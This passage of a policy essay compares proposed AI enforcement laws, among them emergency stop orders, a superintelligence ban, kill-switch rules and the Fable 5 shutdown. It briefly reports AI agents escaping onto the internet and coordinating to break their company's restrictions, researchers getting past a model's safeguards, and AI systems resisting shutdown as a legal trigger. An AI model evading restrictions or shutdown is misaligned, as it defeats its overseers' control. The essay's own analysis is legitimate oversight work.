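A defendant could have difficulty arguing that the order itself was wrong. The bill sends challenges to an order to a separate civil case in the federal district court in Washington, and a final order's validity "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable restriction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), upholding the convictions of wartime meat sellers who had charged too much and could not contest the price limits at their trial, but who had had another way to challenge them. The crime in the FRONTIER Act also covers *provisional* orders, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue before completing a full finding. A developer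 could ask the Commerce Department for a quick hearing on a provisional order, but apart from some constitutional claims it could not go to court until a final order replaced it. A person could therefore go to prison for disobeying an order that later proved unjustified.

Supporters can answer that an emergency order would be useless if developers could ignore it while arguing that it was mistaken. That is a good reason to require them to obey while they challenge the order, but a weaker reason to imprison someone after a court has found it unlawful. Congress could make that finding a defence to the criminal charge and leave the civil penalty in place.

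### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill would go much further because the crime would not depend on an order. A developer would have to judge for itself whether its system fell within the ban, and a wrong judgement could lead to prosecution.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a summary on 3 September, three weeks before the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's definition is narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that equalled people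 at many tasks might therefore have met the summary's definition but not the bill's.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules, so its length would depend partly on how fast the government could hire. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence, to build or sell such systems.

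Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, a person who violated or circumvented the bans and pauses could "in some cases" face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, but employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity. Their support suggests that some people who would have to work under the threat of prosecution think it is justified.

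The sponsors call the penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained that this means legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently stop it from doing business. Dissolution addresses the complaint that a rich company can simply pay a fine. But it also harms employees, customers and small shareholders who had no part in the breach, and a prosecutor might hesitate to seek it against a company that millions of people depend on. The company's model would also still exist, and a buyer or former employee could keep running it unless officials secured the weights. That may be why the sponsors also want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

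### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Sanders-Casar maximum of 20 years is below the minimum sentence in the main American provision on unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the sponsors describe the maximum as similar to existing penalties for that crime. Section 2272 of title 42 of the United States Code sets a prison term of 25 years to life for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority.

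The same section sets a lower penalty for breaking the licensing rules on nuclear material and facilities. A wilful breach carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Training a model during the pause resembles running an unlicensed reactor more than building a bomb, because the developer usually wants a commercial product. By that comparison, the AI penalty would be twice as long as the 10-year penalty for an ordinary nuclear licensing breach.

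The nuclear offences also require more proof of the defendant's state of mind than the Sanders-Casar bill would. The weapons offence requires knowledge and the licensing offence requires wilfulness, but the bill would require only recklessness, so a jury could convict a developer who did not know that the ban covered the model.

The sponsors could reply that a superintelligent system might do more damage than any single weapon, which would justify a penalty at least as severe. This argument rests on the scale of the harm, so it would hold whatever the nuclear penalties were. It is most persuasive when applied to someone who sets out to build a banned system, and less so when applied to someone who misjudges whether a model has crossed a threshold that experts would disagree about.

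### Earlier drafts, and Italy's approach

Proposals for strong enforcement of AI rules are older than either bill. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model law that the advocacy group Center for AI Policy wrote for Congress, combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Permits make it simpler to write a criminal offence, since a prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant needed a permit, lacked one and knew it. Hardware monitoring would help prove the offence, because a company cannot easily deny a training run if officials have records of the chips.

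The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill of December 2024, was more specific about crime. It would have set up an office in the Department of Commerce to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before deployment, a developer would have evaluated its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and sent the office the results. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review them, and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

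Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Every other breach, from a missing data-centre report to a failure to meet cybersecurity standards, would have carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. *Deployment* meant giving people outside the company access to the model, including through an open-source release, so a developer could have kept using a prohibited model internally without committing the crime.

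The draft also had a gap that would have favoured the least cooperative companies. The office could prohibit a model only after a review, and a first review began with the developer's notice. A developer that released a model without notifying the office would have owed the daily fine, but there would have been no prohibition for it to violate. A developer that submitted its model for review and then released it despite a prohibition would have committed a crime. The bill lapsed with that Congress.

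The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same problem. The Secretary could issue an emergency order without waiting for a filing, but would have to know that the model existed and was dangerous. If Larkfield successfully hid its training run, it would probably never receive an order to defy. A criminal chapter that covers only defiance of orders therefore depends on the registration and reporting duties.

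The European Commission cannot prosecute anyone, so criminal law remains with the member states. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 instructed the government to create offences for failing, intentionally or through negligence, to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems, where the failure puts life, public safety or national security in concrete danger. Prosecutors cannot bring charges until a decree defines the offence. Unlike the American bills, the Italian design punishes an omission directly. Because it requires actual danger, it would not cover an honest registration filed 90 days late, which addresses the objection about punishing harmless paperwork failures.

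The table sets out the crimes in the American texts beside the nuclear offences.

| Text | Criminal conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | Violating an emergency order, or directing, inducing or procuring a violation | Wilful | 10 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, 2026) | Violating or circumventing the bans and pauses | Recklessness is enough | 20 years |
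| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed bill, 2024) | Deploying a model that the office has prohibited | Knowing | 10 years |
| Nuclear licensing offence (in force) | Breaking licensing rules for nuclear material or facilities | Wilful | 10 years, or life with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
| Nuclear weapons offence (in force) | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | Knowing | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |

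### Could the ban make existing models criminal?

The main objection to the Sanders-Casar bill concerns its definitions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that the bill would outlaw superintelligence as well as any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and having one is enough for a system to be outlawed. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

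Current models may already qualify. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models could automate research to build smarter AI and could bypass restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling is a *great* acceleration, but the first trait also covers automating research, for which no degree of acceleration is necessary.

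According to Reason, the prohibition extends beyond developers to anyone who possesses, funds or deploys a system with a listed trait, and internal deployment counts. An investor or pension fund with a stake in a leading AI company might be funding such a system, and a hobbyist who had downloaded an open model with strong hacking skills might possess one. The sponsors are unlikely to want the hobbyist imprisoned, but the wording would leave that choice to prosecutors.

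American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. The phrase "could lead to" may be open to this challenge because it requires a prediction, and AI researchers disagree about which abilities lead to superintelligence. The recklessness standard makes the difficulty worse because it could discourage companies from running tests that reveal dangerous development. If a company tests whether its model speeds up research and finds that it does, the test report is evidence that the company knew of the risk, so a company that never ran the test would be harder to convict.

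The sponsors have some good replies. They think today's leading models are already dangerous, so they do not see it as a flaw that the ban would cover those models. The law also often forbids making or keeping dangerous things, such as explosives, before anyone is hurt. And a recklessness standard can reach companies that a wilfulness standard would miss. A company that does not know what its agents are doing cannot be wilfully breaking a rule about them, but it may have consciously taken the risk. The sponsors' press release described an incident, made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

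These replies support a broad ban, but they do not show that "could lead to" gives fair warning of what is criminal. Congress could keep the ban broad and remove most of the vagueness by having the new department publish tests for each trait, and by making it a crime to continue only after the department has told a company that its model failed one. That would bring the bill closer to the FRONTIER Act. The pause needs such a change less, because a developer can estimate whether a run will use 10^25 operations.

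Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a definition, which would be difficult to write because AI already does part of the work of AI research. A definition that included every use of AI to improve AI would cover ordinary programming with an AI assistant, but if the definition included only research without any human involvement, a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

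Some critics object to the ban rather than to prison as a penalty. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the country needs an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but thought a permanent ban by the United States alone went too far. A legislator who agreed could still support criminal penalties for breaking a temporary pause.

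### Paperwork errors and overcriminalization

The other common objection is that criminal penalties would punish people for bad paperwork. Critics use the term *overcriminalization* for the spread of criminal penalties into regulation, where they often apply to conduct that few people would recognise as wrong. They argue that people may not have fair notice that such conduct is a crime, that prosecutors gain too much discretion over whom to charge, and that a conviction means less to the public if it can follow from an administrative mistake.

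AI law could easily add to the problem, because the duties are new, differ between states and depend on technical estimates. Suppose Larkfield's engineers expect a run to use 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and then extend it by a fifth because the model is still improving. The total, 1.08 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold. If exceeding it without a registration on file were a strict-liability crime, the engineers' good faith would be no defence.

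None of the American texts in the table would make that mistake a crime in itself. Even the Sanders-Casar bill requires recklessness. Its lower threshold of 10^25 would cover the whole run during the pause, but a developer that knew the size of the run could hardly plead a paperwork error. The objection is better as a warning about future amendments. A legislature angry after an accident could add "or fails to file" to a criminal clause without much debate about state of mind.

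Requiring proof of intent may protect senior people most, because they can arrange to receive little in writing and leave the details to others. The American criminal law doctrine of *wilful blindness* partly addresses this by letting a court treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. It would cover a chief executive who told staff never to mention the size of a training run, but not one who merely failed to ask.

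### A common compromise

Many regulatory statutes impose civil penalties for omissions, such as a missing registration or a late report, whatever the reason, and criminal penalties for knowing falsehood, deliberate concealment and defiance of orders. An honest but disorganised company would not commit any of these criminal offences, so a prosecutor can prove guilt without asking a jury to decide how careful a developer should be.

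General criminal law already punishes some lies to regulators. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. If the FRONTIER Act became law, an executive who invented a list of owners could face that charge even though the Act sets only a civil penalty. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and the crime is a felony if the person intended to defraud the state. A legislature may still want an offence specific to AI, with a longer sentence for a lie that hides a catastrophic risk.

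Concealment is harder to classify. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive knows the registration deadline and lets it pass, without lying to anyone or destroying records. Formally this is an omission, like a lawyer forgetting the deadline, but it is as deliberate as a false filing. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Silence alone would probably not be enough, but a prosecutor could argue that keeping the run off the company's books was a scheme.

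A legislature could deal with this case by requiring the regulator to send a written demand before any prosecution. A company that appeared to owe a registration would have, say, 14 days to file or explain why the duty did not apply. Missing the original deadline would remain a civil breach, but knowingly ignoring the demand or answering it falsely would be a crime for both the company and the executive who made the decision. A company that had merely forgotten would file within the 14 days and pay the daily penalty. The letter would also settle most arguments about what the executive knew. The regulator could not send a demand to a company it had never heard of, so the statute would still need a separate offence for hiding a training run through false records or misleading answers to suppliers and auditors.

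## The case for stopping the activity

A fine or a prison sentence punishes a breach but leaves the model running unless the company switches it off. A government can instead take away permission to train, release or sell the model. Supporters consider this the decisive sanction because it ends the activity for which the company broke the rule. It can also work quickly. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline in one evening.

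### Why a stop can do more than a fine

A fine makes breaking a rule more expensive, while a stop order removes the gain for as long as it lasts. Larkfield, the invented developer with revenue of $600 million a year, takes in about $1.6 million a day. If all of that came from one model, suspending the model would cost the company that amount every day. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for operating without a registration is $10,000 a day, about 0.6% of the lost revenue.

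The cost of a suspension also scales with the company's size, without legislators having to calculate it. A developer 50 times Larkfield's size would lose 50 times as much revenue, but would owe the same daily penalty of $10,000. A developer close to bankruptcy could not pay a large fine, but can still obey an order to stop. And a company whose training run is suspended loses time against its rivals that it can't recover.

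However, a stop order takes away only future gains. If Larkfield has already raised $50 million from investors by keeping a training run secret, it keeps the money. If it has published the model's weights, an order against Larkfield will not recover copies that others have downloaded. A legislature that relied on stop orders alone would let companies keep whatever they earned before officials found out.

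The order also needs a penalty behind it. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for a single continuing violation of an emergency order is $10 million a day. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and have $90 million left. For the largest developers, compliance would depend more on the courts. The US Attorney General could ask a federal judge for an injunction, and the judge would have to grant one on proof that someone had violated the order or was about to. If a company defies the injunction, a judge can increase the fines for contempt until it obeys. Wilful defiance of the emergency order could also lead to prison.

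### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only for an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning a present or impending risk of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the bill defines as catastrophic. A missed filing would not qualify. But the U.S. House of Representatives text also lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce the registration rule, which is a milder way to stop an unregistered company. A judge could order Larkfield to stop training until it filed, and filing might take the company an afternoon.

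The emergency procedure begins when the Secretary makes a *preliminary determination* that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then issue a *provisional order* without completing a technical assessment. The developer would normally receive notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the Secretary decides that the danger leaves no time for this, the written reasons must accompany the order, and the developer must promptly afterwards get its chance to fix the problem.

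Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield on 1 March. The order takes effect at once, and Larkfield has until 11 March to apply for an expedited hearing. If it applies on 4 March, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 3 April, 30 days after receiving the application. At the hearing, Larkfield can see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it.

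The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless a final order replaces it sooner or the Secretary decides on the hearing, in which case it lapses seven days after that decision if that is earlier. Because Larkfield applied quickly, the order will lapse by 10 April. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a *final order* while the provisional one is still in force. This requires a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must also have applied them to the model. A final order issued on 10 April would lapse after 90 days, on 9 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The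 Secretary must lift the order earlier if the risk has gone or Larkfield has met the order's conditions. Larkfield can ask for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

Only the federal district court in Washington can review the order, and Larkfield must keep obeying it unless the judge suspends it. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the filing. The court decides whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, judges usually accept a reasonable official decision even if they would have decided differently.

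A developer must generally wait for a final order before going to court, so the Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days under a provisional order, let the order lapse and apparently never have to defend the evidence to a judge. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although committees in both houses of Congress would receive a copy of either within three days. Congress could close the gap in judicial review by letting a developer challenge a provisional order after it had lapsed.

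### Licences for the verifiers

The bill's licence is for the independent verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. They would have to report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the organisations after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate assessment plans.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding that its plan was materially misleading, that it had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or that a change had compromised its independence. The same would apply if the Under Secretary found that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, that the verifier had failed to meet its legal duties, or that a model it verified had not reached an acceptable level of safety. In that last case, the verifier could keep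 its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

That exception gives verifiers a good reason to put bad news in writing. They need one because developers pay them, and the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The bill also sets no fine for careless work, so a careless verifier's main risk is losing its licence.

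A verifier must also refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which connects the routine assessments to the emergency power. If only two or three organisations have verifier licences, revoking one could leave several developers without an assessor, and the Under Secretary might tolerate poor work to avoid that. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether there were enough verifiers.

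### Other American designs

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would allow developers to deploy a model only if they cooperate with the federal evaluation programme that Biometric Update described. A developer that deployed without cooperating would owe at least $1 million a day. Because this is a minimum, unlike the maximums in the FRONTIER Act, a court could not reduce it to a token amount. But developers would only have to take part in the evaluation, not pass it. A developer that submitted a dangerous model for testing could apparently still release it, and officials would need some other power to prevent that.

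A draft under negotiation in the Senate would give AI developers a *duty of care*, meaning an obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, but negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). By mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks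 stall out in Senate*).

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from very large AI systems to keep the technical means to shut those systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, but only after a "covered incident." Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include, even if nobody is harmed, a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend.

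A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. After a hearing, the department could itself impose a penalty for disobedience of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company might have to persuade officials or judges to end a shutdown that would end automatically under the FRONTIER Act.

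Anthropic has circulated its own draft legislation in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence. It would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, so a judge would review a shutdown before it happened rather than weeks later. The review need not be slow, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so. But a judge with no technical staff would have to assess a new model that quickly, and might refuse the order because the evidence was hard to follow.

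| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not complying with the federal testing programme | Nobody, since the ban applies automatically |
| Senate draft | The government judges the model unsafe | Federal government, with details unsettled |
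| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court |

None of the five is law, and the three that members have introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the FRONTIER Act, had hoped a committee would take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

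### China's filing regime

China can already suspend a generative AI service when its provider breaches a filing duty. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Under them, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If it refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

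That sequence has some appeal for an honest company that has filed late, since it can file and carry on. But the assessment also covers a model's output, including on politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Florida, argued that China had turned registration into licensing, and that its government could now veto both AI products and their output. The change did not need a new statute, because an office that can decline to accept a filing can refuse permission, even if the law calls the procedure registration.

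New York's registration rule has a similar structure, but the office there has no authority over the model. That protection would weaken if a legislature later required companies to also file "a satisfactory safety assessment".

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic received the order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its less powerful models stayed available, Fortune (2026) reported.

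The Commerce Department acted under export control law after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform restricted cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence was a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). A White House official, speaking anonymously, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

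Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic and the government had negotiated in private, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

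They evidently learned that the government was willing to act. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI gave a small group of partners early access to GPT-5.6 instead of releasing it openly as planned, which it said was at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

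This is strong evidence that a stop order works quickly and affects companies other than the one that receives it. No fine for a late report has changed a competitor's launch plans within two weeks. The episode is weaker evidence for using stop orders to punish breaches, because the government acted on a security concern and did not accuse Anthropic of failing to register or report anything.

The FRONTIER Act might not have shortened the shutdown. To issue a final order, the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a few minor software flaws would hardly support that finding. But a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic would have gained written reasons and a right to a hearing, but a judge probably would not have reviewed the order before it lapsed. The AI Kill Switch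 Act would not have allowed an order unless the researchers' work counted as a covered incident.

### Customers who depend on the model

A shutdown harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. A hospital or software company that relies on one model may need weeks to move to another. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about the Lieu–Moran bill. Officials know this, so they may hesitate most to shut down the models with the most users, and a developer could then reduce its risk of a stop order by making itself indispensable.

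Regulators could partly meet this objection by issuing narrower orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict one use of a model, one group of users or one means of access. A model that helps people write cyberattacks could lose its programming tools and still answer a nurse's questions. The Lieu–Moran bill would have Homeland Security consider slower service, disabled features and a move to a backup system or earlier version. It would also require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

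Officials could also suspend training of a developer's next model before restricting its current one. Nobody outside the company depends on a model that is still in training, so the losses would fall almost entirely on the developer. Suspending training is therefore a better sanction for a hidden training run than for a dangerous product already in wide use.

### Weak evidence and political misuse

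Officials who issue an emergency order will often have poor evidence, since waiting for better evidence could defeat the purpose. Supporters reply that a mistaken suspension costs revenue and inconveniences users for some weeks, while a mistaken failure to act could lead to deaths. That is a good argument for allowing short orders on weak evidence, but it becomes weaker each week an order lasts, because the government has had more time to test the model.

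The Atlantic Council article proposed a stricter standard for widely used products. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before it acted and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The FRONTIER Act sets longer periods and allows a provisional order based on a *risk* of harm, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. A reasonable compromise would keep the bill's lower standard for the provisional order but shorten the 45-day period.

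Deadlines are a weaker safeguard against political misuse. The James Madison Institute warned that a government that controls a developer's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including over the content a model may produce. The Center for American Progress, on the opposite side of politics, imagined an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The American Enterprise Institute also worried that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors.

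The government's wider dispute with Anthropic gives these fears some basis. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over military use of its models. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. This doesn't prove that the Fable 5 order was retaliation, but secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

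The FRONTIER Act would limit opportunities for misuse by making its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down an order made any other way. But the rule covers only restrictions made for that reason, so officials who relied on export control law and cited an ordinary cybersecurity risk, well short of a catastrophe, could argue that it did not apply. Congress would have to extend the rule to restrictions on other security grounds to prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order.

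Some critics distrust this administration but still accept the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepted that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

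Ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seems to reject requiring permission. Section 3 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

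This clause has little legal effect, though opponents of licensing can cite it as a statement of federal policy. It establishes only that section 3 does not authorise a licence. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls, and Congress can still create a licence by statute.

The order may even have made licensing easier, because it also told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for coverage. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that a mandatory system would need such a test. By late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary licensing regime in practice, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

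Under a licensing statute, a developer would at least know which models need permission, what they must pass and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, so a developer without access to it could not tell whether releasing a new model would risk the next order.

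## The case for correction before punishment

The first argument for helping Larkfield to register, and for reserving sanctions for companies that refuse or repeat the breach, is that the rules are new. In New York, even the maximum penalty for failing to register is open to dispute. If no court has interpreted a rule, fining a company for misreading it may punish bad luck as much as carelessness.

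Safety practice is also new. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended in *From Principles to Rules* that lawmakers begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. They assumed that experts still understand the risks poorly and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Under a broad principle, a company and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether the company has complied, and a meeting may settle the matter better than a lawsuit.

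Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. If the first developer to describe an incident frankly is sued for $1 million, lawyers at its rivals will advise shorter reports, which can be nearly useless without being false. EU officials learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, and a company that expects a penalty for candour may not publish a post like that. These effects are plausible, but AI regulators have too short a record to show how large they are.

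### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave this approach its best-known form in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion and advice at the base. The levels above are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. Officials normally start at the base, move up only if the company does not respond, and come back down when it does.

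Ayres and Braithwaite thought that companies have mixed motives. Some managers want to obey the law, others only compare costs, and many do both at different times. A regulator that starts with punishment antagonises managers who would have cooperated, and they begin to look for loopholes. But managers who are comparing costs will exploit a regulator that only persuades.

Part of the argument comes from game theory. Over many years, both sides do best if the company complies and the regulator is lenient, but the company can gain in the short run by cheating. The regulator therefore plays *tit for tat*, cooperating until the company cheats, then punishing it, then forgiving it once it complies. If hiding a problem saves Larkfield $2 million, and discovery would bring two years of close inspection costing it $4 million, hiding the problem still pays on average whenever the chance of discovery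 is below half.

The theory therefore depends on a regulator that can detect cheating. It also depends on a severe sanction that companies believe officials would use, because that threat makes them take friendly advice seriously. The regulator needs milder sanctions too, since few companies would expect it to close them down for filing a form late. Officials must also deal with the same companies repeatedly, so that they can punish or forgive a company's earlier conduct.

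Frontier AI easily meets the last condition because there are few large developers. But officials who meet the same few companies every month may come to see things as the companies do. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information and power to sue as the regulator. The New York and Illinois acts lack that safeguard because they bar private lawsuits.

### Japan: advice without penalties

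Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no penalties. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice.

The Act therefore has only the base of the pyramid. Officials can still use older laws, such as those on data protection, and a company may follow the advice to avoid bad publicity or a stricter statute later. That may be enough for an established company with a reputation in Japan, but it gives officials little to use against a developer that intends to hide something.

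### South Korea: small fines, deferred

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative or "high-impact" AI, which covers sensitive uses such as medicine. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, developers may also have to assess and reduce the risks of advanced systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American laws.

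Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* listed three breaches that carry the maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative when a large foreign company must have one, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglects its risk assessments therefore faces no fine until the Ministry of Science and ICT has ordered it to correct the fault and it has refused. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this sequence, but the most severe penalty here is very low, since Larkfield takes in $20,000 about every 17 minutes.

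The ministry has also deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim noted that the deferral also covers corrective orders. The government had refused to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*. Companies have therefore had to comply since January 2026, but they face little risk of punishment during the deferral if they do not.

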